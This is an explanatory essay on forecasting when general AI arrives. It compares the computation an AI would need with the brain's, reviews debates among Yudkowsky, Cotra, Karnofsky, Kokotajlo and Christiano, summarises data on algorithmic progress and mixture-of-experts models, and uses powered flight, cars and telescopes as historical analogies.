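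Taking more steps in sequence can reduce the total work, as when looking up a word in an alphabetical list of a million. Someone who can make comparisons one after another opens the list in the middle, discards half, and repeats, which takes about 20 comparisons. Someone who has to make all the comparisons at once needs about a million. With two rounds, about 2,000 are enough, a thousand to find the right stretch of the list and another thousand to search within it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a spreadsheet program on a computer that ran at 100 steps per second. It might need a billion processors, but that wouldn't mean spreadsheets inherently require so much computation.

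This is a good reason to think speed can help, but it does not show how much. In the word list, going from one round to 20 saves nearly all the work, but going from 20 to a billion saves nothing more. The brain already has time for 100 sequential steps in half a second and many thousands in a few minutes of thought. A fast machine needs far fewer operations only if much of thinking resembles a search in which steps beyond those keep reducing the total work.

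Today's AI systems also make little use of the advantage. GPT-3, for example, passes each word or fragment of a word through 96 layers in sequence, about as many steps as the brain can take under the 100-step rule, and does an enormous amount of arithmetic in parallel in each layer. Newer models that write out long chains of reasoning take many more steps in sequence, but each word or fragment they write requires another pass through the whole network.

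Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about precision. A computer can imitate a noisy component by adding a random number to an exact one, which takes very little computation. Getting exact results from noisy components takes more. If each component gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and errors are independent, a majority vote of five is needed to bring the error rate below 1%, and a long calculation needs a much lower rate than that. Yudkowsky accepts that neurons could be wired to add 16-bit numbers exactly, but they would need more synapses than a chip needs transistors.

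However, the brain's figure already includes part of this advantage. Carlsmith counted the FLOP an ordinary computer would need to reproduce the brain's signalling, not the noisy events themselves, so the estimate includes a conversion from noisy components to exact ones. Much of what brains do well also doesn't need precision. Engineers run neural networks on 8-bit and even 4-bit numbers with little loss of quality, which suggests that perception and language can tolerate a lot of noise.

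These advantages matter far more for some tasks than for others. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky mentions a person adding 16,986 and 11,398. A chip does this in one operation. If the person takes five seconds, a brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s does the equivalent of 5 × 10^15 operations in that time, though most of them have nothing to do with the sum. For recognising objects in pictures, Carlsmith's comparison with the visual cortex implies that a machine needs one to ten times as many operations as the part of the brain that does the job. So r is less than a quadrillionth for arithmetic but may be above one for vision. An AGI has to do both, but it can use a calculator for the arithmetic, so the total computation it needs depends on the tasks for which nobody has found an efficient algorithm.

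Yudkowsky's third reason is that evolution has had little time to refine general intelligence. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only about six or seven million years ago. But animals have been seeing, moving and learning for hundreds of millions of years, and most of the human brain does jobs that other animals' brains do too. If human intelligence is mostly a larger version of old learning machinery, evolution had plenty of time to refine it. The argument is strongest if human intelligence depends on a recent mechanism that other apes lack, but biologists do not know whether it does.

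Humbali, a character in the dialogue, suggests that r might be very large because the brain is the only known example of general intelligence, and so a machine might have to simulate it molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky thinks this extremely unlikely, since it would mean that no designer could simplify anything evolution had produced. He is more willing to believe that neuroscientists have overlooked some process inside neurons that takes a lot of computation, such as the slow changes that strengthen their connections. Discovering such a process would raise the estimate for the brain, but a machine might still achieve the same effect with little computation.

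Karnofsky is unwilling to bet on software well over a hundred times as efficient as the brain's, which amounts to putting r above roughly a hundredth. This is a judgement about what will happen first rather than what is possible, and he bases it on the field's recent history. When he wrote, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had produced most breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been one of the main contenders for most of the history of AI. Researchers may have changed approach more often before 2012, but he thinks this was probably because they were making less progress. He therefore sees little reason to be confident that something quite different will have taken over by 2040.

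Yudkowsky prefers to imagine a textbook from the future that explains how to build an AI that runs on a home computer from 1995. That computer performed perhaps 10^8 operations per second, so r would be about a ten-millionth. This is compatible with Karnofsky's view because nobody has the textbook. Even if an AGI could in principle run on an old home computer, one built with what people know in 2030 might still need a data centre.

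### Hardware, knowledge and the requirement

Yudkowsky combines these considerations in his three-part model of available hardware, available knowledge, and the hardware required at each level of knowledge. On this model, AGI becomes possible when

hardware available at time t ≥ hardware required with the knowledge available at time t

The computation a task needs falls as people learn more. In Yudkowsky's example, someone with an unlimited computer in 1960 might have had no quicker way to get an AGI than to re-run evolution, which would take about 10^43 operations. By 2020, researchers knew about gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in the direction that reduces its errors. Yudkowsky credits this with cutting the requirement by ten orders of magnitude, and he expects later discoveries to cut it further.

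Of the three parts, the size of the gap between the computation AGI requires and the most anyone can now afford matters most. Suppose the computation used in the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year and better algorithms cut the requirement threefold a year, the rates Epoch AI has estimated for recent years. The gap then closes by slightly more than one order of magnitude a year. If AGI requires a million times as much computation as anyone can now afford, it becomes possible in about six years, and if it requires a trillion times as much, in about 12. If algorithms halve the requirement only every two and a half years, those times become about nine and 18 years. Forecasters can estimate both growth rates from records, but they have no record of the size of the gap, so they turn to the brain to estimate it.

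Cotra's forecast allows for growing knowledge by halving the computation required every two to three years. Yudkowsky objects that this treats research as a way of making one procedure more efficient, when researchers often replace the procedure. In 1988, people wrote a chess program and ran it. They might adjust how much it valued a knight against a bishop, but they did not first train it using millions of times as much computation as it took to run. Nobody then could train a network more than about three layers deep, because the signals used to adjust the early layers faded or grew out of control. A forecaster relying on what was known in 1988 could hardly have guessed that training would become the main use of computation.

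A change of procedure doesn't necessarily ruin a forecast, though. Cotra's trend depends only on the total fall in the computation required, whatever causes it, and if researchers replace their procedures often enough, the average rate will include the effect. Researchers can partly measure whether the fall is regular enough for this to work.

### How much better algorithms have helped

Christiano used data from a researcher named Hippke to compare two chess programs in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Fritz won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, and Stockfish 8 was released in 2016. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 over later versions that contain a neural network because he wanted to compare only the computation used during play, and developing a network takes a lot of computation beforehand.

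Someone using Stockfish's algorithms could have won the 1995 championship for about a fiftieth of what the actual winner spent on computation. Running the old algorithms on modern hardware would have cut that spending by a factor of well over a thousand. So hardware contributed more than software, even though investment in software had grown much faster.

Christiano then pointed out that the answer reverses if the goal is to match the best programs of 2015. Old algorithms improve so little with extra computation that no practical amount would bring them to that level, so software matters far more than hardware. Both answers are correct because they measure the value of the same algorithms at different levels of play.

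Charlie Steiner, another commenter, suggested a formula that fits this pattern. A fixed chess program gains less and less from each doubling of computation, so its strength grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the computation. If better software adds strength at a steady rate, then, leaving out the constants,

strength = log(log(computation)) + t

where t is time. With computation growing exponentially, log(computation) is proportional to t, so in suitable units strength grows at a rate of 1/t + 1. The first term is the contribution of hardware and the second is that of software. Hardware dominates early on and software later. Steiner called this eyeballing a graph, and other tasks may behave differently, but it shows how a forecaster could look at the early years of a field and wrongly conclude that hardware would always matter more.

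Shulman read the chess results as evidence that programmers mostly adapt their software to the hardware they have, because new algorithms also work badly on old machines. Steiner answered that modern Stockfish beats the old programs on equal resources, except on computers too old to have enough memory to load it. He agreed that programmers adapt to their hardware, but thought software could still change the amount of hardware an AGI needs by more than 20 orders of magnitude.

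For neural networks, the best-known early measurement uses AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success in 2012 began the deep learning boom. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI worked out how much computation later designs needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on the same pictures. By 2019, the amount had fallen 44-fold. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip about every two years, would have cut the cost of computation about 11-fold. So better algorithms contributed more than typical hardware improvement on this task, unlike in the 1995 chess championship win.

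Language models have improved faster still. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to predict text at a given level of accuracy had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. This is close to Epoch AI's recent threefold figure.

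| What people measured | Period | Average fall in computation per year |
|---|---|---|
| Playing chess at the level of the 1995 champion | 1995–2016 | 1.2-fold |
| Training a network to AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Training a language model to a given accuracy | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Epoch AI's estimate for leading models | Recent years | 3-fold |
| Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Future | 1.3- to 1.4-fold |

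Over a decade, a 1.7-fold annual gain would make algorithms about 200 times as efficient, and a threefold annual gain almost 60,000 times. The chess figure is for running a program, while the others are for training one. A method that reduces the computation needed to train a model does not necessarily reduce the computation needed to run it, so the last four rows are more relevant to Cotra's anchors than to Moravec's comparison with a working brain.

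### Gains that grow with scale

A single annual rate may be the wrong way to describe this progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, equivalent to halving the computation needed about every nine months. They trained small language models without important inventions of the period to measure how much each had contributed. Together, these inventions accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other improvements from the published literature still left the total below a hundredfold.

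Most of the missing gain appeared only when Gundlach and colleagues compared designs at different sizes. The transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, made better use of extra computation than the older LSTM, so its advantage grew with model size. Allowing for this, they could account for a gain of almost 7,000-fold, most of it from replacing LSTMs with transformers. For small models, algorithms had improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied.

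The saving from a better matrix multiplication algorithm also depends on the size of the matrices. Ignoring fixed overhead, moving from n³ to n^2.25 operations saves a factor of n^0.75, which is about 30 for matrices with 100 rows and 1,000 for matrices with 10,000. Similarly, if an old training method needed C operations to reach a certain accuracy and a new one needed C^0.9, the saving would be about 30-fold when C is 10^15 and 300-fold when C is 10^25, even if nobody had improved the new method in between.

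If an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, hardware and algorithms don't improve separately, because some of the measured progress in algorithms comes from companies paying for larger training runs. If companies stopped expanding those runs, that part of the progress would stop too, and a forecaster who assumed a steady threefold gain would be too optimistic.

The results also suggest that past gains were less steady than a smooth curve implies. If one design change produced most of the gain over 11 years, another gain that large may come next year or may not come in the next 11. Yudkowsky's criticism of Cotra's steady halving was therefore partly right, although he expected neither method to give useful dates. But transformers appeared in 2017, and Epoch AI's estimate suggests that rapid gains have continued since then. Some of those gains come from using transformers at larger scales,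 but researchers have also improved the training data and how they divide computation between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from.

### Whether old algorithms stop improving

Yudkowsky tested Cotra's assumption by applying it to the past. If better algorithms halve the computation a task needs every two to three years, algorithms became about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. Programs using 2006 methods should then have been able to match any AI achievement of 2021 with 50 times the computation. A program using 2006 methods should also have been able to play Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky thought both conclusions were obviously false.

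Kosoy raised the same difficulty with Shulman, who had argued that hardware explains more of AI's progress than research effort does. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning, the standard search method of older chess programs, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable increase in computation. She also asked whether, with such an increase, support vector machines, a popular method before deep learning, could match modern image recognition, and phrase-matching chatbots like the 1966 program ELIZA could equal GPT-3. If no reasonable increase would be enough, it makes little sense to say that the new methods are a certain number of times as efficient as the old ones.

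Xu answered with his model, in which each algorithm gains much from extra computation only within a certain range. Inside the old algorithm's range, the new one may have only a modest advantage. Purely as an illustration, he suggested that at small scales, using AlphaGo's methods instead of alpha-beta pruning might be equivalent to having about ten times as much computation. At larger scales the two can't be compared this way, because alpha-beta pruning can't reach the same performance at all. This would explain why Christiano found a 50-fold gain at the level of the 1995 champion but no meaningful figure at the level of 2015.

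The Netflix Prize shows how an algorithm can limit the benefit of more computation. Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to predict customers' film ratings, and published a very large set of ratings for entrants to use. Yudkowsky recalls that the winning entry of 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 separate models. A modern engineer with that much computation would train one big model. In 2007 that didn't help, because wider networks brought little improvement and the usual methods could not train deeper ones successfully. Averaging many models to cancel out their errors was one of the few ways to get better results from more computation.

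Kosoy drew a conclusion from Xu's model that weakens much of Cotra's forecast. If every algorithm eventually runs into diminishing returns, the ones Cotra extrapolated from will too, and researchers will switch to others. The new algorithms might require a quite different amount of computation for a network of a given size.

The comparison of LSTMs with transformers partly supports both Xu and Kosoy. Transformers took over from LSTMs as computation grew, as Xu's model predicts. But LSTMs kept improving as they got larger, though more slowly than transformers, so some amount of computation would let an LSTM match a large transformer, even if that amount is far too large to be practical. Researchers can only estimate it by extrapolating from smaller models, and the estimate becomes less reliable the further they extrapolate. For methods as primitive as ELIZA's, Kosoy is surely right that no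 such amount exists.

### Mixture-of-experts

Yudkowsky gave mixture-of-experts as an example of how a new method could undercut Cotra's calculation. In an ordinary, or "dense", network, every parameter is used to process every piece of text. A mixture-of-experts network contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each piece. Most of the parameters are unused at any moment, so the network can store a great deal without performing many operations.

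Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that he would not have drawn attention to the method if he had thought it promising, because he did not want to help anyone build AGI sooner. Earlier that year, Google researchers had reported that their Switch Transformer, a network of this type, could train up to seven times as fast as a comparable dense model with the same computing resources. At Cotra's assumed rate, a sevenfold gain would take six to eight years.

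By 2025 the method had become standard among the leading models whose designs are public. DeepSeek used it for V3, and Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot and OpenAI all released models of this type in 2025. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each piece of text, about one in 18. A dense model of equal ability could have fewer than 671 billion parameters, so the gain in efficiency may be less than 18-fold.

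GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every piece of text, at about two FLOP each, or 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 7 × 10^10, a fifth as much, and is a far more capable model. But training it took about ten times as much computation as training GPT-3, because DeepSeek trained it on almost 50 times as much text. The method has reduced the computation needed for each example, and companies have used the saving to train on more examples, whereas Yudkowsky had imagined that it might let engineers train "slices of brains" on fewer.

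Mixture-of-experts is still deep learning trained by gradient descent, so it is not the kind of new approach that Yudkowsky thinks will eventually replace today's methods. But he had said that even a modest change within deep learning would make Cotra's figures inaccurate if it reduced the computation needed faster than the assumed trend. Cotra's parameter count is especially vulnerable because she inferred it from the number of operations a brain-sized model would perform. With mixture-of-experts, a designer can choose the number of parameters and the number of operations almost independently, so an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s no longer determines how many parameters there are to train.

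## What flight, cars and other machines show

Nobody can calculate r, the ratio of the operations an AGI needs to those the brain uses, so people on both sides have looked at other things that evolution produced before engineers did, especially aeroplanes. A plane works very differently from a bird and uses far more fuel, which suggests that biology is a poor guide to machines. But powered flight arrived at about the time when engines matched bird muscle in power per unit of weight, so that biological figure seems to have been a good guide to its timing.

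### Why an efficient brain does not show that AI is hard

In 2021 Kokotajlo tried to refute a common type of argument that AI will take a long time. People who make it start from some property of the brain that seems important to how it works, such as energy efficiency, the chemistry inside neurons, or the ability to repurpose tissue after an injury. They reason that nobody knows how to give an AI that property and that evolution took a long time to produce it, so transformative AI is probably far away.

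Someone in the late 1800s could have objected to flying machines in the same way. Birds flap their wings, while designers were planning fixed wings and propellers. Nobody knew how birds steered without crashing or how a buzzard could glide to the horizon without flapping, and few people realised that air moves upwards as well as sideways. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without closing most of these gaps in knowledge.

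Kokotajlo's reply concerns what counts as evidence. By Bayes' rule, a new fact changes the odds that AI is hard by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the fact if AI is hard ÷ chance of the fact if AI is easy)

Kokotajlo argues that the human brain would be just as intricate, puzzling and efficient even if AI were easy, in the sense that a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be transformative. These traits are therefore almost as likely if AI is easy as if it is hard, so observing them barely changes the odds that it is easy.

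The argument depends on why natural selection would favour an efficient brain even if a crude one could do the same things. A much larger brain would use more energy and make birth harder. It might also need more experience to train, and an animal with a longer childhood has more chances to be eaten before it breeds, so instincts that reduce learning are an advantage. Refinement through evolution also takes few extra resources, because millions of individuals live and die over millions of generations anyway, whereas a company pays for every redesign and stops when the product is good enough.

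Kokotajlo also suggests that most of the brain's built-in structure may exist to give animals suitable goals rather than abilities. An animal whose brain began as a blank slate might be able to learn anything and still leave no descendants, because it would not want the right things. Evolved things are generally hard to understand, even when a simple machine can do the same job. For example, engineers still lack a complete theory of flapping flight.

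These are good reasons to discount the brain's efficiency, but other biological facts might also matter. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once, as far as anyone knows. This is weak evidence that intelligence is harder to produce than flight, because a large brain may be a net disadvantage for most animals. The argument also gives no reason to think that AI is near, because a likelihood ratio of one doesn't change the odds.

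On Kokotajlo's account, a sound objection has to show both that transformative AI needs the missing property and that researchers won't acquire it soon after they have large enough models and long enough training runs. The second requirement is hard to meet, because researchers with more computation can search for designs automatically, make the design problem easier by building larger models, and copy ideas from biology. An objection to early planes based on energy efficiency would not have met the first requirement, because they flew despite using energy far less efficiently than birds.

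### Engines and bird muscle

Kokotajlo also offered some evidence for brain-based estimates. A research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected the power and weight of historical engines, concentrating on those built before 1910, and plotted their power-to-weight ratio against the date. The ratio improved over time, and powered flight came about when it reached that of bird muscle.

Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. For most of the steam engines, he had only the weight of the whole locomotive, perhaps half of which was engine, so those points should be somewhat higher. The bar for muscle represents a single species of bird. Kokotajlo argues that these limitations make little difference, since an outstanding engine would probably have left some record, and doubling or halving the figure for muscle would move the bar only slightly on the chart.

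The Wrights' engine had a power-to-weight ratio similar to that of bird flight muscle. It produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 80 kilograms, or roughly 110 watts per kilogram, compared with something like 100 to 200 for the muscle.

Physics explains why this quantity mattered so much. For a plane in level flight,

power needed = weight × speed ÷ glide ratio

A plane's glide ratio is how many metres it travels forward for each metre it drops with the engine off. The Wright Flyer and its pilot weighed about 3,300 newtons (340 kilograms), flew at about 13 metres per second through the air, and had a glide ratio of about 6. The propellers therefore had to deliver about 7 kilowatts. Because they lost some of the engine's power, the engine had to produce about 9 kilowatts (12 horsepower). The plane could not have stayed up with a much weaker engine of the same weight.

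Birds obey the same equation, so their muscles were a reasonable guide to the engine a plane would need. But an engineer who knew the equation could have calculated the requirement without looking at a bird. Nobody has a similar equation for intelligence, so nobody can check whether Kokotajlo's key variables for AI, network size and training time, determine success in the same way. AI also has no obvious equivalent of leaving the ground, because its abilities improve gradually and at different rates for different tasks.

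### Hindsight and the problem of control

Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight was the key variable before seeing the data, looked up the Wrights' engine halfway through the first draft, and commissioned the chart later. That is better than trying many variables until one fits, but Kokotajlo still had an advantage over a forecaster in 1880, because anyone writing in 2021 knows roughly how planes work.

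In the usual story, the Wright brothers succeeded because they understood control, which their rivals didn't. They studied birds, tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and learned to steer gliders before they added an engine. Kokotajlo accepts that insight and experiment determined who would fly first, but thinks engines determined the decade in which it happened.

The record of the Wrights' rivals supports this, but only weakly. In 1894 Hiram Maxim's steam-powered machine produced enough lift to break the rails that held it down, but he had no good way to control it in the air. Samuel Langley's 1903 machine had an engine with nearly four times as much power for its weight as the Wrights' engine, which their mechanic had built in about six weeks. Langley's machine fell into the Potomac River twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Some inventors therefore had enough power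 nearly a decade before anyone made a controlled flight.

A nine-year delay hardly matters when predicting the decade in which flight would arrive, but it would matter a great deal when estimating how much computation AI needs. If effective compute kept growing at its recent rate of 10.7-fold a year, it would grow more than a billion-fold in nine years. So even if AI resembles flight and succeeds within a decade of hardware matching the brain, it could require many orders of magnitude more computation than the brain does.

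More power doesn't always make control easier. Kokotajlo imagined engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight to show how brute force can replace ingenuity. Such engines would allow a crude craft with rotors and a low centre of gravity. Readers pointed out that a low centre of gravity does not keep such a craft upright, and Kokotajlo agreed. Somebody would still have to solve the control problem, although electronics have since made that easy.

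The power a plane needs also depends on how well people know how to design one. The *Gossamer Albatross*, a pedal-driven aircraft of plastic film and light tubing, crossed the English Channel in 1979. By Kokotajlo's estimate, human muscle at its best has about a tenth of the power of bird muscle for its weight, so judging by the engine chart, this aircraft should not have been able to fly. But it weighed under 100 kilograms with its pilot and needed only about 300 watts. In 76 years, better design had cut the power needed per kilogram to roughly a tenth of the Wright Flyer's. The figure from bird muscle worked as a forecast because engines improved faster than aircraft design before 1903. In AI, better algorithms have been reducing the computation a task requires almost as fast as computing power has grown.

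Flight is also only one case, and a reader suggested nuclear fusion as one with the opposite lesson. The Sun's centre is at about 15 million degrees. Experimental reactors passed that temperature decades ago without becoming power stations, so a forecast of fusion power based on temperature alone would have been far too early. A useful reactor has to release energy much faster than the Sun's core, which produces only a few hundred watts per cubic metre, and it can't rely on gravity to hold its fuel together as the Sun does.

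Kokotajlo calls the flight case weak evidence and wants a thorough study of other attempts to build something with an obvious counterpart in nature. If flight proved typical, he would consider it strong evidence for short timelines. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* proposes such a study. It lists problems that both engineers and evolution have solved, such as jumping, pumping blood, detecting light and sticking to surfaces, and suggests tracking the engineered solutions over time. That would show how often machines become useful at about the point where they match an organism, and on which measures.

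### How much energy flight takes

AI Impacts did complete a comparison for flight, *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), which covers two animals and nine machines. It measures how far each flyer travels on a given amount of energy, and also multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass to give heavy aircraft credit for moving more. The table shows selected results from the later version, AI Impacts (2020), which the group updated in 2022.

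| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |
| *Gossamer Albatross* (pedal-powered) | 0.19–0.46 | 2–4.6 |
| *Spirit of Butts' Farm* (model aeroplane) | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
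| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered drone) | 112 | 1,490 |

The blog post *flights of wonder* sums up the original results as "Evolution mostly won". A monarch butterfly can fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry, not counting energy from the wind. The best machine of 2020 by distance per unit of energy was a model aeroplane that had crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of petrol. The butterfly went 3,000 to 20,000 times as far on the same energy. But measured by mass times distance, the albatross was only two to eight times as efficient as the Boeing 747.

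A monarch butterfly can fly much further than a 747 on the same amount of energy, mostly because it is so much lighter. The butterfly weighs about half a gram, while a loaded 747 weighs almost 400 tonnes. After adjusting for mass, the 747 is more efficient.

AI Impacts added the Zephyr in 2022, which changed the conclusion on mass times distance and put engineers ahead of the albatross by nearly two orders of magnitude. That lead comes mostly from how the energy was counted. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the 56,000 kilometres of a 26-day flight by the energy in one full battery charge, although the plane recharged from sunlight every day. Counting one charge for each night reduces the score from 112 to about 4.3. If the motors used as much energy again in daylight, the score would be about 2.1, in the middle of the albatross's range.

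The albatross has help too, since the study does not count the energy it gets from the wind. An equation related to the one for power shows how much help. In still air,

mass × distance ÷ energy = glide ratio × efficiency of the engine or muscle ÷ g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A 747 has a glide ratio of about 17. UBC's *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying*, from the University of British Columbia, puts the efficiency of modern aircraft engines at about 35%, up from 17% half a century earlier. That gives 17 × 0.35 ÷ 9.8, or 0.61, the same as AI Impacts' central estimate. An albatross has a glide ratio of about 20 and muscles that are 20 to 25% efficient, which gives only 0.4 to 0.5. Its measured score is several times higher, presumably because it soars on the wind. Without wind, the bird and the airliner would be about equally efficient.

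This agreement between a bird and a jet comes from physics that applies to both. *Planes II* opens with the question of whether flight must use a certain amount of energy per ton and per kilometre, for a 100-gram Arctic tern as for a 300-ton Boeing. UBC answers that physics closely constrains this amount. Evolution and engineers can each improve the glide ratio and the efficiency of the power source, but neither can change them by a factor of a million. Intelligence may have no such constraint. For arithmetic, at least, a chip needs less than a quadrillionth of the operations a brain uses.

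### Two biological figures, two different forecasts

A forecaster in 1890 who used the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle to predict when powered flight would arrive would have been right to within about ten years. Energy efficiency would have been a much worse guide. The Wright Flyer was between 23 and 140 times less efficient than an albatross, measured by mass times distance, and no fuel-burning aircraft in the study has reached even the lowest estimate for the bird.

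Engine power determined whether a plane could fly at all, while energy use determined how far it could go. The Wrights' first flight lasted 12 seconds, so almost any fuel consumption would have been good enough. Energy efficiency became important later, when airlines had to pay for fuel. This history is a good reason to treat the brain's 20 watts as a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, since an AI's energy use affects its running cost more than whether it works. It is also a reason to reject the rule that no biological figure can ever predict a technology.

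But the energy forecast does much better with a different animal. The Flyer's highest estimate by mass times distance, 0.061, is just below the monarch butterfly's lowest, 0.065. A forecaster who chose the butterfly could have dated the invention of the aeroplane almost perfectly, using a quantity that had little to do with it. With several animals and measures to choose from, it is easy to find a match after the event. Kokotajlo's variable is more credible than the one used with the butterfly because there is a physical reason for it. For AI, the analogy alone gives no such reason.

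### Cars, legs and telescopes

In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander uses cars, planes and telescopes to explain Yudkowsky's objection to assuming that AI needs about as much computation as a brain. Cars do not have leg muscles, and planes do not flap their wings. Telescopes form images in the same way as the lenses in our eyes, but Alexander thinks the two differ by too many orders of magnitude to be compared.

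The energy use of cars supports this objection less than their mechanics do. A runner uses about 4.2 joules to move each kilogram one metre, and a horse uses about half that. A 1,500-kilogram car that burns 7 litres of petrol per 100 kilometres uses about 1.5 joules. Although the car has wheels and an engine instead of legs, its energy use per kilogram per metre differs from the horse's by less than a factor of two. The runner goes about eight times as far as the car on the same energy because the car is much heavier.

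Part of this agreement is accidental. Wheels waste much less energy than legs, as cycling shows, but car makers have used the saving to build heavier and faster vehicles. A car also needs a road, which a horse does not. For an electric car, the comparison also depends on whether one includes losses at the power station. The car uses several times less energy than a petrol car if one counts only what it draws from the battery, but including those losses removes some of that advantage.

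Telescopes are the reverse case. Telescopes and eyes both focus light by well-understood optics, but a 10-metre mirror collects about two million times as much light as a 7-millimetre pupil. Astronomers built large mirrors to see things that no eye can. Alexander's examples show that similarity of mechanism is a poor guide to similarity of quantity, in either direction. We therefore can't conclude that r is far from one because AI works differently from a brain, or that it is close to one because artificial and biological networks have similarities.

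### Christiano's survey of natural and engineered designs

Cotra based her number for r partly on Christiano's comparison of human technologies with natural ones. *Biological Anchors* reproduces the comparison's nine entries as a table. They range from solar panels, which capture sunlight about ten times as efficiently as plants, to several products that take about 10,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts, or about 10,000 times as long to recover that energy.

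Many of the entries are quick estimates. A dialysis machine uses 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, or roughly 170 watts on average. Christiano guessed from the kidneys' share of body weight that they use about half a watt, so the machine would use more than 300 times as much power. But kidneys are unusually active organs and account for about 7 to 10% of the body's energy use at rest. On Christiano's figure of 80 watts for the whole body, that is 6 to 8 watts, so the machine uses only 20 to 30 times as much.

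The comparison of manufacturing costs is rougher still, because it converts the price of a product into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. On that basis, a solar plant needs about 4,000 days of sunshine to generate as much energy as went into making it, while the fastest-growing water plants double in half a day. However, the price of a solar plant includes wages, land and profit as well as energy. Direct estimates of the energy used to make the panels usually give a time of a year or two.

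The gaps also change over time. Christiano puts Nvidia's V100 chip at about 50 × 10^12 FLOP/s on 300 watts, which makes the brain 300 times as energy-efficient if it performs 10^15 FLOP/s. An ordinary processor from 2000 performed about 5 × 10^8 FLOP/s on 20 watts, making it two million times less efficient than the brain. The H100 of 2023 narrowed the gap to about 35-fold. Some of the improvement comes from using less precise arithmetic, but the ratio fell by more than four orders of magnitude in 23 years, so nature's advantage over engineers is not fixed. Alexander makes the same criticism about solar power, which was several orders of magnitude worse than plants a few decades ago and may be better than them in a few more.

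Christiano mentions a selection effect that makes the survey's gaps look smaller. For many organs, a replacement 100 times less efficient would be useless to a patient, so few companies try to make one. A survey of existing products leaves out machines that were too inefficient to build, and AGI might have been one of those for decades.

None of the nine entries measures r, which is a more basic problem. Most compare energy, weight or cost. The entries for chips compare the energy used per operation and the energy used in manufacture, and neither comparison shows how many operations an AI needs to do what a brain does. Cotra therefore had to assume that the ratio for computation would resemble the ratios for other resources. Her factors, ten for running a model and a thousand for the lifetime anchor, are both at the bottom of Christiano's ranges.

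In December 2025, a researcher who defends the method accepted much of this in a discussion under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). The researcher thinks the best answer to Yudkowsky is that people have tried such comparisons in a few cases where they know the answer, and that the method "kinda sorta works". The researcher concedes that the support is small and fragile, and lists what would make it more convincing: a rule for choosing what to measure, more examples, repeats of the survey with the technology of 1950 and 2000, and a theory that explains the result.

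The figures for cars, cameras and chips do not fit well with the theory that, at any given time, engineers should lag behind nature by about the same factor in everything. The reasoning might be that evolution and engineers both search a vast range of possible designs and stop well short of the best one, so how good a design they reach depends mainly on how much of the range they have searched, whatever the product. But by mass times distance, a car roughly matches a horse, while Christiano puts light detectors 1,000 to 10,000 times behind the eye. The gap for chips has also shrunk much faster than the gap for aircraft engines, whose efficiency has only doubled in 50 years.

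The table nonetheless influenced Alexander, who concluded that nature usually does better by a few orders of magnitude and that a forecaster can add that to the margin of error. This fairly describes the products in the table, and it makes a ratio of a trillion look unusual for a technology that people use. But it gives a forecaster little reason to choose a ratio of ten over a thousand or a tenth.

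### Learning from few examples

People learn from far less data than AI systems do, and Kokotajlo treats this as a hard case for his view. The difference alone is not a serious objection, because planes work even though a bird that used as much energy would starve. It becomes one if data efficiency (how few examples a learner needs to reach a given skill) passes both of Kokotajlo's tests.

For the first test, he sketches an argument inspired by one of Cotra's. Some jobs, such as driving trucks or working in a call centre, produce plenty of data, but an AI that could do only those would not be transformative. Transformative AI would have to do things like manage corporations, lead armies, design chips and write papers on AI theory. A slow learner would make many serious mistakes in such work, and by the time it had enough experience, the world would have changed.

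The argument for the second is that researchers have tried for decades to make AI learn from less data. Larger networks learn more efficiently, but the trend suggests they would still learn less efficiently than people after growing by a few orders of magnitude. An automated search for a better design might take as much trial and error as evolution did. Efficient learning also doesn't seem to require a large brain, so if researchers can't achieve it in small networks, they have little reason to expect it in large ones.

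Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but was not persuaded. He had made up its claims because they would convince him if true, but he had not checked them, and some seemed false. He also suspected that somebody in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight required a bird's energy efficiency or control. Energy efficiency turned out to be unnecessary, and control was easier than people had feared.

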